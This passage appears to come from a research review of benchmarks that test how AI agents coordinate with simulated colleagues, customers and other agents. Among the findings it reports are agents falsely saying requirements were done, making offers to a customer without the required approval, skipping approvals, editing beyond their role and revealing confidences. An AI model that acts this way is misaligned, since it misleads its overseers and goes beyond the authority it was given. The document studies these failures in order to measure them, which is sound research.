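In the note for METR, Kwa advises against giving an agent with an 8-hour horizon every task shorter than 8 hours. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when errors are costly and hard to spot. METR can't estimate a horizon at 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no agent could pass 99% of them and every model's horizon would be zero.

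Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a firm can automate. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take longer to fix. To work out the time saved, Kwa would measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job themselves. Most of this is articulation work around the agent, which the horizon doesn't measure. Agents also do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when it is graded automatically.

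### Long tasks that one person can do alone

Longer benchmark tasks are less likely to resemble how people work. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can trivially split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task. This rule is sensible for measuring difficulty, but Kwa notes that most months-long human tasks require collaboration, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

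Kwa thinks there is no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean, because METR has no tasks in which a person gives feedback over several turns. It might mean that the agent could replace someone on a three-year project if a manager gave it the usual feedback, or that it could do the person's whole job without any feedback.

Cotra, who works at METR, suggests that coordination might matter less than this implies. A month's software work often divides into pieces that several people can do at once, unlike debugging one failing test, which is hard to split up. If large projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, then agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep far more detailed records than people have the patience to keep.

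Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that their tickets and task lists don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without it might take two months. That time would be spent on articulation work, similar to what Grinter's developers had to do when they put their separately written code back together. Cotra offers this as a guess, and the two-month figure is an illustration.

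One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the hours one person would need. The team's time would include some waiting and handing over of work. But if the agent still did the task alone, a longer horizon on this scale wouldn't show that it could work in a team.

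## Experiments that keep the task and change who holds knowledge and authority

To measure how much worse an agent does when it has to work with others, researchers can give it the same task twice, once with everything it needs and once with some of that held by other people. A single score can't show this difference. Suppose an agent gets 80% of a set of service-date tasks right when all the documents are in a folder, but only 45% when it has to get the facts from a consultant and a benefits administrator. The agent can evidently do most of the calculations, and the 35-point difference comes from whatever changed between the two versions.

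For each task, researchers subtract an agent's success rate on the distributed version from its rate on the centralized version, then average the differences over all the tasks. A task with difficult arithmetic is difficult in both versions, so its technical difficulty largely cancels out. But the two versions usually differ in more than one way, and the average difference reflects all of those changes.

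### Eighteen customer-service tasks in three arrangements

Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, took 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, an older customer-service benchmark. Their software, Incognita, runs each task in three arrangements of the same knowledge and the same 15 tools:

- The agent has all the tools and uses them itself.
- A simulated colleague called Vega has all the tools. The agent knows this and has to send Vega a message for every lookup or change.
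- Six simulated colleagues, with names such as Aster and Boreal, each have some of the tools. The agent sees their names but has to find out who can do what.

In all three, a simulated customer reveals a fact only when the agent asks for it. A program compares the final state of the shop's database with the correct one, and a language model also checks some of the tasks.

Hsu and Lu ran four OpenAI models three times on each task in August 2026, for 216 trials per arrangement. They ran another 216 trials in the original τ-bench software, which brought the total to 864, to check that moving the tasks into Incognita had not changed them much. The average success rate was 85% in the original software and 83% when agents used the tools themselves in Incognita. It was 74% with Vega and 45% with the six colleagues.

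Before the main runs, Hsu and Lu had chosen the step from Vega to the six colleagues as their main comparison:

| Model | With Vega | With six colleagues | Loss in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 (December 2025) | 76% | 13% | 63.0 ± 17.0 |
| gpt-5.4 (March 2026) | 70% | 41% | 29.6 ± 13.8 |
| gpt-5.5 (April 2026) | 74% | 63% | 11.1 ± 22.0 |
| gpt-5.6-sol (newest of the four) | 76% | 65% | 11.1 ± 20.5 |

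All four models did worse, and the interval excludes zero for the two older ones. With only eighteen tasks, the data for the two newer ones are compatible with both no loss and a loss of about 30 points.

Agents scored 4 to 15 points lower when they had to go through Vega than when they used the tools directly, and the intervals for all four differences include zero. Depending on one colleague whose job the agent already knows therefore seems to be much less of a problem than depending on several whose jobs it has to discover.

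When working with Vega, the four models score nearly the same and gpt-5.2 does as well as any of them, but it falls far behind when working with six colleagues. An employer who chose a model by its centralized score would have had no warning of this. Hsu and Lu noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, and the differences that survive a correction for multiple comparisons all involve gpt-5.2, so the pattern may reflect the weakness of one older model more than a general problem with benchmarks.

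Besides changing who holds the tools, the arrangement with six colleagues gives the agent more people to write to than the one with Vega, and more of the participants are language models. Each colleague has a narrow role, and nobody tells the agent what the roles are. The colleagues refuse requests outside their role and never suggest someone else. Agents sent between 5.4 and 7.3 questions per trial to participants who couldn't answer them, compared with at most 1.9 when they worked with Vega. In a real office, people who get a question meant for a colleague will often say whom to ask, so this experiment may make finding the right person harder than it usually is. Hsu and Lu propose keeping the six colleagues but telling the agent what each can do, which would show how much of the loss comes from the search.

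### Poor questions and poor answers look alike

When agents had the tools themselves, they mostly failed by making the wrong change. When they worked with six colleagues, 94 of the 118 failed trials ended without the agent trying to change anything. In 72 of them, the agent had approached the right participant for a missing fact but still didn't have everything it needed.

The models had to find the right colleagues and also get them to act. Every model contacted at least 62% of the colleagues it needed, but gpt-5.2 got only 27% of them to act, compared with 75% for gpt-5.6-sol.

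Hsu and Lu can't tell whose fault those 72 failures were. An agent might have asked Aster about an order without giving the order number, or it might have asked properly and been wrongly refused. In both cases, the software records that the agent sent a message and that no valid lookup followed. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to read the exchanges and judge whether a competent colleague could have answered. Nobody has done this, and the arrangement with the most simulated colleagues also has the most opportunities for bad answers.

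gpt-5.5 played the colleagues for all four models, so a fixed rate of bad answers can't explain why gpt-5.2 failed to obtain needed facts in 37 of its 54 trials and gpt-5.6-sol in only 10. The newer models probably asked better questions or persisted for longer, though gpt-5.5 may also understand questions from itself and its successor more easily than questions from older models. Bad answers could still account for some of the loss that all four models share. It is also unclear whether simulated colleagues behave like people, which is a wider problem for tests of this kind.

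### More information, but no more finished assignments

Incognita's tasks are short, and agents can do most of them when they have the tools. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests much larger jobs. It has 101 software assignments, each in a different real code repository, and places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handoff and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. Hidden tests then check the agent's code.

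*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article about the benchmark, reports that the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average and that the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. An agent has eight hours. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only eight of the 101 assignments, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% but completed only seven. None of the other nine models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

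Xuan also gave two models the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for both GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, but neither completed more assignments.

GPT-6 Astra missed 37 points in the normal version. With the full specification, it recovered about 16 of them, or 43%, and still missed the other 21. Obtaining requirements is therefore a substantial obstacle, but it explains less than half of the failed tests.

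The unchanged number of completed assignments is harder to interpret, because a single failed test makes an assignment incomplete. If an assignment had 20 independent requirements and the agent met each one 63% of the time, it would complete the assignment in about 0.01% of attempts. Raising the rate for each requirement to 79% would raise the completion rate only to 0.9%. Real requirements are not independent, or GPT-6 Astra would probably not have completed eight assignments, but the example shows that an agent can meet many more requirements while completing few more assignments. The sample is also small enough that a modest gain could easily go unnoticed, since eight completions out of 101 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

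The failures in Claude Opus 5.5's runs suggest that "coordination" needs a careful definition here. The model sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, yet obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait and, according to Cornelißen, it never followed up in 153 of 450 such cases. In 56% of the failed tests that could be traced to a requirement, the model knew the requirement but implemented it incorrectly. It also reported 826 requirements as done, of which 255 failed their tests.

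An agent with a complete specification doesn't have to chase colleagues for requirements, but it can still lose track of those requirements, fail to check its work or write an inaccurate handover note. Gerson and Star's list of articulation work includes monitoring as well as assembling, so an ethnographer could reasonably count some of these as coordination failures. Falsely reporting that a task is done, for example, causes problems for the next person. But forgetting one requirement while writing 3,000 lines of code is also a technical failure, and Xuan's comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining 21 points is due to each kind of failure.

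### Fixing a phone directly or through its owner

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison using simulated technical support for a phone company. Some repairs require an action on the customer's phone, such as turning off airplane mode. In the normal version, a simulated customer operates the phone and the agent has to explain what to do. In the other version, the agent operates the phone itself.

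On 114 tasks, gpt-4.1 succeeded 34% of the time when it worked with a customer, 18 points lower than when it worked alone. o4-mini succeeded 42% of the time with a customer, 25 points lower than alone. Both models date from April 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is for current agents.

The two versions differ in information as well as control. When the agent worked alone, it also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as fixing it. A customer support worker would normally have to work this out by talking to the customer. Annotators also found that the simulated customer made errors that prevented success in three of 50 conversations (6%), which could explain about a third of gpt-4.1's loss.

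The agents generally did better with a customer described as an office administrator at ease with a phone than with one described as a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming. How hard it is to work with someone therefore depends partly on who that person is, which an average over all customers does not show.

On short repairs, agents scored 30 to 40 points lower when guiding a customer than when working alone. The gap was under 20 points on long repairs, but this doesn't mean that long repairs need less cooperation. Agents guiding a customer almost never succeeded when a repair took more than seven actions, so their score could not fall much further.

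### Agents that work with other agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human side with agents. Each of its 652 tasks involves adding two features to the same software. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. In one condition, a single agent adds both. In the other, two agents add one each in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time, and the researchers then merge the results.

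Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models, succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent building both features. A smaller experiment with 46 tasks suggests that larger teams do worse, with success falling from 68.6% for two agents to 46.5% for three and 30.0% for four. If each extra agent had only added another feature with the same independent chance of failure, the rates would have been about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The steeper fall suggests that agents in larger teams also interfered with each other more often.

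Pairs of agents that could send messages succeeded about as often as pairs that couldn't. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating, which reduced conflicts between their edits. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to an agent ignoring what its partner had said it was doing, and 32% to broken promises.

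Grinter's developers also had to combine overlapping changes, but they could sit at one terminal and look at each other's code. The agents in CooperBench could not see their partner's copy, so they had to trust a partner's message that some code was finished. Part of the loss may come from this isolation rather than from poor teamwork. The experiment also included no human pairs working under the same restriction.

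*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable result by dividing the work differently. A Planner reads the full requirements but can't edit the code, an Executor edits the code after reading only a brief, and a Verifier decides whether to approve the result. The operating system enforces these limits. When agents were only asked to keep to their roles, Verifiers tried to edit the code 3.6 times as often. The team's pass rate hardly differed, so it would not have shown on its own that one agent was doing another's job.

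On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the team's average partial score was 0.5 points higher than that of a single agent with full access, a difference that could easily be chance. But the team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of the tasks where the single agent did worst, and 7 to 10 points lower on the three fifths where the single agent did best.

Kim and colleagues take this to mean that teams help when an agent can't make progress alone. That may be right, but choosing tasks by the single agent's score would produce some of the same pattern by chance. Some tasks are in the bottom group because the agent had a bad run, and almost any second attempt would look better. Kim and colleagues test three other explanations but not this one.

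The Verifier, which was meant to catch mistakes, approved 49% of the submissions that the grader rejected. Removing it raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. But *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalyses TeamBench's published runs, finds that removing the Verifier lowered the rate of complete passes by 11 to 12 points across six models and 28 tasks.

The two analyses use different tasks, models and measures, so both could be correct. The sign-off may also explain some of the difference between them. TeamBench's default grader requires a final approval file, which single agents often forgot to write. The team beat a single agent by 35.4% to 15.9% under that grader. When a missing file no longer counted as a failure in the reanalysis, the figures were 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference was no longer significant. A team without a Verifier has no agent assigned to write the file,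 so it may be losing points for the same reason.

*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) scores the approval process and the code separately. It turns bug reports from SWE-bench into 250 scenarios for teams of four or five agents. Only one agent may edit the code, another has to approve the specific files it changed, and a third runs the tests and submits the result. The instructions describe this process, so the agents have to follow it but not discover it.

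Agents were often better at following the process than at fixing the bugs. Teams of Claude Opus 4.7 completed the required steps in 84.8% of scenarios. Wang and colleagues tested the code from three teams on every scenario. The best team fixed only 35.2% of the bugs, and for each team, most runs that completed every step still produced code that failed. The 35.2% figure doesn't show how much coordination reduced performance, because agents work from a cut-down copy of the repository, typically four files, and might have failed to fix many of the same bugs alone.

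When an agent responsible for an approval couldn't read its records, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 waited for the approval until they ran out of turns, while teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V3.2 usually submitted the code without it. A print-shop worker would probably have asked a manager whether the job could go ahead. Neither waiting nor skipping the approval solves the problem, but an employer might much prefer one failure to the other.

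### Why the effects differ

The matched comparisons disagree about how much agents lose when they depend on others:

| Experiment | Models | Everything in one place | Divided among participants | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incognita | Four OpenAI models, December 2025 to mid-2026 | 74% (with Vega) | 45% | Completed tasks |
| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | About 79% | 63% | Tests passed |
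| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | 8% | 8% | Completed assignments |
| τ²-bench | gpt-4.1 | About 52% | 34% | Completed tasks |
| τ²-bench | o4-mini | About 67% | 42% | Completed tasks |
| CooperBench | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50% | 25% | Completed pairs of features |
| TeamBench | Gemini 3 Flash | Baseline | 0.5 points higher | Partial score |

Some of the disagreement comes from technical difficulty. An agent that completes 8% of assignments with full information can't lose more than 8 percentage points when it has to ask for that information. The same limit applies to agents that have almost no chance of finishing a long phone repair, and in CooperBench the gap between one agent and two was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. A small drop on very hard tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent coordinates well. If agents become able to build SWE-CoWork's software from a complete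 specification, they should start to finish noticeably fewer assignments when they have to gather that specification themselves.

The results of CooperBench and TeamBench differ for another reason. Agents in both know their partners' roles, yet success halves in CooperBench and barely changes on average in TeamBench. In TeamBench only the Executor is supposed to edit the code, whereas in CooperBench two agents change overlapping code at the same time. Simultaneous work may be what lowers success. Incognita is consistent with this, since its agents lost little when they passed every request to Vega and waited for the answer, but no experiment has varied simultaneity on its own.

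Whether talking to others helps also seems to depend on what the agent already knows. Switching off messages made little difference in CooperBench, where each agent has the full description of its own feature and can write it without consulting its partner. In SWE-CoWork, colleagues have information the agent needs, and a model that sent almost no messages learned almost nothing.

Newer models lost less than older ones in Incognita, but that result covers only one company's models on 18 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer still, lost 16 points on the tests in SWE-CoWork. The two results should not be compared directly, because Incognita counts finished customer requests and SWE-CoWork counts tests within much larger jobs. Readers can't subtract a general percentage from a centralized score to predict how an agent would do among colleagues.

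None of these matched comparisons changes who holds authority without also changing who holds knowledge. Incognita changes both, SWE-CoWork's full specification changes only what the agent knows, and τ²-bench gives the agent a problem summary along with control of the phone. In the merger example, a researcher could leave every document in the agent's folder and change only whether a manager has to approve the disputed dates. The difference in scores would then show how much needing permission, rather than information, hurts the agent's performance.

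## Simulated workplaces with colleagues

Office workers usually have several approvals to get and facts to find at once, amid requests, deadlines and interruptions that often conflict. To test agents under these conditions, researchers build simulated workplaces with staff, records and, in some newer ones, a whole working day.

*TheAgentCompany*, an early example from 2024, imitates a small software firm. Agents browse its internal websites, write code and message simulated coworkers. The best agent at the time, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24.0% of the tasks. Hua and Lian (2026) point out in *WorkWorlds* that each task creates or resets its own environment, so nothing an agent does in one task affects the next. According to Barres and colleagues, the coworkers mostly serve as sources of information. In the merger example, a benefits administrator simulated this way would answer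 the agent's questions but wouldn't press it for an early figure or ask it for something confidential.

### How CoworkerBench runs a workday

CoworkerBench, from November 2026, gives the agent a job rather than a task. Barres and colleagues built 100 workdays in 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing. The agent starts the day knowing its position, name and address, and has a folder of the material a new employee would get. Some work is already waiting, such as unanswered requests and earlier commitments. The rest arrives by mail, chat and calendar.

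A language model plays the 482 colleagues. Each has a role, some degree of authority and something they want that day. Across the 100 workdays, 68 colleagues outrank the agent but only have the authority to make requests, so an agent that obeys everyone senior will get some things wrong. The grade depends on 566 checks, 162 of which cover things the agent must not do. The agent passes a workday only if it passes every check for that day.

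A program called the orchestrator controls when colleagues act, because otherwise two runs of the same day would soon have little in common. A colleague gets a turn only when something from the agent reaches them or the script calls for it. Colleagues mostly choose their own words, though. The script has a colleague speak first 422 times and fixes the wording in about a third of these. If a scripted event doesn't happen as written, the researchers discard the run.

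The simulated clock moves only when the agent acts or chooses to wait. Each turn advances it by 30 seconds, however long the model thinks. An agent that misses a deadline has therefore usually done things in the wrong order or waited too long.

### The offer to the advertiser

In the television task, where a network broadcast displaces a local show, Astra 6.2 did most of a programming director's job well. It updated the listings, passed on the revised schedule and kept the newsroom informed. On one of its two failed days, it missed only one of 12 checks.

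That check concerned the advertiser whose show had lost its slot. Because of her contract, which was in the agent's files, the sales manager had to agree in writing before the agent offered her a replacement. The agent offered her a slot before getting that agreement, and she replied as if the slot were available. On one of the two days, the agent gave her a time to tune in and withdrew it the same afternoon.

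Writing the email takes no skill, but the agent had to know that a programming director's authority to decide what goes on air doesn't include promising this customer a slot. The mistake is easy to make, and other models made it too when they judged the result. Barres and colleagues had five models read both failed days three times each, without seeing the checks. All 30 readings concluded that the agent had handled the day well, and 19 described the offer and approved of it. Fable 5.2 reasoned that "the slot is hers to schedule".

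On other tasks too, four of the five models objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the benchmark's grader had failed. An employer who asked a second model to judge the first one's work would miss most such failures. Models did much better when they were given the checks. The benchmark's grader, which is also a language model, reached the same verdict as two human reviewers on 97.8% of checks once the reviewers had discussed them. So a model can apply written limits, but writing them is coordination work that many firms have never done.

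### Failures that cluster in particular tasks

At its highest reasoning effort, Astra 6.2 passed 68.2% of single runs. If every task had that same chance of success and the runs were independent, it would solve about 32% of tasks in all three runs (0.682³) and about 97% at least once (1 − 0.318³). It actually solved 50.0% in all three runs and 84.0% at least once, so its failures cluster in particular tasks. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval for the 50.0% figure is 40.4% to 59.6%, which is entirely above 32%.

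| Model, at its highest tested effort | Single run | At least once in three runs | All three runs | All three, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 17% |
| Astra 6 | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% | 10% |
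| DeepSeek 4.1 | 17.7% | 35.5% | 5.4% | 1% |

Astra 6.2 had three scored runs on each of 94 tasks. It always solved 47 of them, sometimes solved 32 and never solved 15. The 15 unsolved tasks account for about half of its failed runs, but an employer could learn to avoid them. The 32 inconsistent tasks are a bigger problem. The figures imply that after Astra 6.2 passes a task once, it has about an 83% chance of passing the next time, so a successful trial is informative but far from a guarantee. In half of the inconsistent tasks, the agent did something it should not have done in at least one failed run, like making the offer to the advertiser.

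Fable 5.2 solved nearly as many tasks at least once as Astra 6.2, and many more than Astra 6, but it was no better than Astra 6 at solving a task every time. Someone who used the middle column to choose an AI coworker could easily pick the wrong model.

The scores may be slightly too high. Reviewers checked 73 runs that the grader had passed and, after discussion, failed eight. The scores are also rising quickly. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed 20.3% of single runs on the same tasks, less than a third of Astra 6.2's rate in November.

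### Finishing the work and holding back

Barres and colleagues sorted the checks by whether their difficulty is technical or organizational. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the 238 technical checks and 69.7% of the 328 organizational ones. The gap persisted when the researchers defined the two groups differently.

Agents did worst on 74 organizational checks of discretion and fairness, passing 61.3% of them, compared with 76.3% of the other organizational checks. The 74 checks included keeping a confidence, raising a colleague's mistake in private and not treating an unproven accusation as fact. The most common failure was revealing a secret while refusing to share it.

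This doesn't show that coordination is generally harder for agents than technical work, because the researchers deliberately chose technically easy work and kept a task only if at least one of four models had failed it at least once. All four had failed 46 of the 100 tasks. In SWE-CoWork, where the programming is also hard, agents often failed at requirements they already knew. The task filter also means that 50.0% is not an estimate of the share of office work that Astra 6.2 can do reliably, since keeping easier tasks would have raised the figure.

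When nine models ran at a higher reasoning effort, they failed 30% fewer of the organizational checks that require an action but only 10% fewer of those that forbid one. More reasoning apparently helps agents complete more of the required work but does little to keep them from taking forbidden actions.

Keeping confidences was also hard to predict from other abilities. Barres and colleagues compared 15 models' pass rates with their scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. The index correlated at 0.87 with the pass rate on all other checks but at only 0.30 with the pass rate on keeping confidences. The lower figure is based on 36 checks, and people and the grader agreed less often about these than about the rest. The difference between the correlations was no longer significant when the researchers left out the four models used to select tasks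 and two of their successors. These results are a reason to test discretion directly, but they are not yet good evidence that it improves separately from other abilities.

### Professionals in the agent's seat

For comparison, 54 American professionals from business and finance did some of the same workdays, with the same simulated colleagues. On 186 workdays, the researchers could compare them with the agents check by check:

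| Kind of check | People | Average agent | Astra 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organizational, apart from discretion and fairness | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The average agent was ahead on everything, but its 1-point lead on discretion was too small to distinguish from zero (interval −11 to 15). In a finer breakdown, the agents' leads on honesty and on judging risk were also too small to distinguish from zero. Astra 6.2 led on every kind of check.

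The conditions heavily favoured the agents. The participants were new to the firm, and their clock ran at eight times normal speed, so they had at most an hour for a day's work. An agent could read a long handbook in one turn, which took 30 simulated seconds. On 126 of the 186 workdays the participants had an AI assistant, but it couldn't open spreadsheets or documents.

In one part of the study, participants working without the assistant fully passed only 6.2% of workdays, on tasks that most models also failed. Professionals surely do better in their real jobs. The participants thought they would, or probably would, have met 204 of 286 missed checks there. But their estimates of how well they had done were unrelated to their scores, so their opinion isn't strong evidence either.

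The time pressure probably didn't affect all the checks equally. Someone who runs out of time fails the checks that require an email but passes those that forbid one. Many discretion checks are about what not to say, so people may have matched the agents on them partly because they sent so little. The study compares agents with hurried newcomers, somewhat like METR's contractors, and can't show how an agent compares with an employee who has known the sales manager for years.

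### A second simulated workday

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on 56 nine-hour days in simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has to keep up with routine duties and a project across departments while new events arrive, and only colleagues can complete some parts of the project. Programs check the results, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited, and a single lapse fails the day.

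Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. With only 56 workdays, chance could move Fable's figure by about 12 points in either direction. Fable's 69.6% equals 39 of 56 days, so it looks like a single-run rate. It is therefore most comparable to Fable's 57.3% on CoworkerBench, rather than the 36.0% it solved in all three runs.

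Scores drop more steeply from the leaders to the rest on ORGWorld than on CoworkerBench, where only three of eleven models scored below 20% at their highest effort. One reason may be that a full day contains more ways to fail. If a day had 20 independent duties, an agent that met each one 98% of the time would complete 67% of days, and an agent that met each one 92% of the time would complete 19%. Handling many tasks at once may also be hard in itself. In *CORPGEN*, a Microsoft study from February 2026, agents completed 16.7% of their tasks at a quarter of the full workload and 8.7% at the full workload.

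Barres et al. say that the simulated colleagues in ORGWorld speak lines its builders wrote. This makes the days easier to repeat and grade, but an agent can't persuade a colleague whose lines are fixed, so the two benchmarks test somewhat different things. On both, a few recent models get through most simulated days, but even these models fail about a third or more.

### Company history and work nobody assigns

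Employees also work at companies that have a history. Most builders create an environment to suit a task. Hua and Lian instead reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's historical data, chose which employee the agent would be and on what date, and only then introduced a task. Two experts wrote eight tasks based on real events at the firm. They also picked the files they thought each task needed, as the builder of an ordinary benchmark would.

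The experts typically selected nine files, while some of the employees could see 775. Three models met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with everything the employee could see, a difference of 8.7 points (interval 1.0 to 15.6). Almost all of the difference came from how often agents found the necessary evidence. They read it for 90.4% of the criteria with the selected files and 72.8% with full access, but once they had read it, they did about equally well in both conditions.

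Choosing the files is therefore part of the job, and a benchmark builder who does it for the agents raises the score. The choice is also partly a matter of taste. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average. Preselecting files doesn't always help, since in one task the agents did worse with either expert's selection than with the whole archive.

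Hua and Lian still tell the agent what to do, but *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) leaves out that instruction as well. The agent gets access to one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files in a company with six months of simulated history, and has to work out what the employee owes to whom. Real requests are mixed with ones that somebody has already answered and ones meant for colleagues. The agent first lists the tasks it has found, then carries out the ones that match real obligations. A program checks what has changed in the workspace.

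On 120 tasks, 17 models scored between 0.23 and 0.70. The weaker ones mostly failed to notice the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 60 of the 120 tasks, which accounted for 65% of the credit it lost. Models in the middle found most tasks but often didn't carry them through, and the strongest failed mainly while doing the work.

A more capable model thus seems to need less help finding its tasks. But every request in AutoBuddy gives the details needed to complete it correctly, such as the recipients or the document to update, and the agent has permission in advance for everything it does. An agent that takes on a colleague's task by mistake loses precision in the discovery score but never gets to do the task, so it can't cause trouble. AutoBuddy tests whether an agent notices work, and CoworkerBench tests more directly whether the work is the agent's to do.

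### Whether simulated colleagues behave like people

The best evidence about simulated people concerns customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries play the customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, based on five runs with a simulated customer, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%.

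The averages are close, but the results for individual levels are further apart. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved 60% of the time in simulation. Some of the first difference is probably chance, since an agent can easily fail five times at something it can sometimes do. Chance doesn't explain the second difference so well, because it would pull a 60% task towards the average rather than below it. But there are only three tasks at each level.

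The simulated customers were also a worse guide to the agent's results with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English than with white speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the first group and 50.6% with the second.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong.

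If the same bias applies to colleagues as well as customers, agents in simulated offices face too little of the reluctance that hospital staff meet when a patient refuses to cough. Simulated colleagues could also be less helpful than real ones. Participants in the CoworkerBench study complained that their simulated colleagues were terser and more formal than real ones, and the simulated colleagues in Hsu and Lu's experiment never redirected a question.

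Barres et al. tested whether agents' scores depend on which model plays the colleagues. Three agents repeated 30 tasks with colleagues played by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 or Astra 6.2. No agent's score changed significantly, though the test could have missed changes of roughly 7 to 14 points. Similar scores with all three models also don't show that any of them resembles a person. The researchers had people take the agent's role, but to find that out they would need people to play the colleagues.

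Some results depend more than others on how realistic the simulated colleagues are. Astra 6.2 offered the slot before the sales manager had answered, so the manager's realism hardly affects that result. But whether an agent can win over a hostile manager, or resist one who keeps insisting, depends almost entirely on how the simulated manager behaves. The results on overstepping are therefore more trustworthy than any results on persuasion.

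### Mercor's stake in the result

Mercor, the company behind CoworkerBench, recruits experts to produce data for AI developers. It benefits if developers conclude that existing tests are too easy and that better ones require human judgment, and the paper reaches both conclusions. Surge AI is in a similar position. It promotes its own simulated company, a computer hardware retailer, by arguing that other training environments are often "too sterile to be useful".

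A commercial motive is more likely to affect which tasks the builders keep and what they emphasize than to produce false scores. Barres and colleagues state their selection openly and released the code and all 100 tasks, so others can check whether the offer to the advertiser deserves to fail. They also published the weaknesses of the human study. ORGWorld, which Wong built separately, supports the general finding that agents are unreliable over a whole simulated day. But the results Wong reports don't separate technical from organizational failures, so the finding about discretion still depends on Mercor's benchmark.

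### What a simulated day leaves out

The simulations cover much more of the field-study checklist than ordinary benchmarks do, but mostly within a single day or task:

| Simulation | What the company's past consists of | How colleagues take part | How long the agent's actions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Data that the tasks need | They answer messages | One task |
| CoworkerBench | Standing documents, open threads and earlier commitments | They reply, press, refuse and start conversations | One day |
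| ORGWorld | A handbook and business systems | They complete parts of a project | One day |
| WorkWorlds | A real firm's files up to a set date | Mainly through records | One task |
| AutoBuddy | Six months of simulated events | Through messages and documents | One employee's tasks on one date |

CoworkerBench includes almost no tacit knowledge, partly because it keeps grading fair by testing agents only on what they could have found out in the simulation. A simulated colleague can know an unwritten rule and explain it when asked. But the benchmark can't grade an agent on a sense of which records to distrust if nobody could put that sense into words.

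CoworkerBench also rules out some coordination by controlling when simulated colleagues act. They don't talk among themselves unless the script makes them, and meetings can't happen as live conversations. The London Underground staff in Heath and Luff's study kept trains running by overhearing one another. An agent in CoworkerBench can read a channel it belongs to, but there is no steady flow of conversation between colleagues for it to overhear.

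Good workers sometimes act before they have formal approval, as the printers did when they started regular orders without a form. CoworkerBench rewards agents for acting decisively within their own authority, and 72 of its checks test this. But participants found its rules about hierarchy stricter than those at their own workplaces. A programming director who had worked with the same sales manager for ten years might know she would agree to the slot and make the offer with her tacit approval. The benchmark has to treat that as a failure because its programming director and sales manager met for the first time that morning.

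The simulation also ends with the workday, so it leaves out the later consequences of a mistake. In the merger example, nobody discovers the wrong service dates until an employee complains a week later, and by then the agent's run would have ended. Similarly, a simulated colleague whose secret the agent gave away on Monday is no more guarded on Tuesday. For people at work, losing a colleague's trust may be the worst result of giving away a secret, and it would also make the agent's next task harder.

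## Agents observed and judged in real projects

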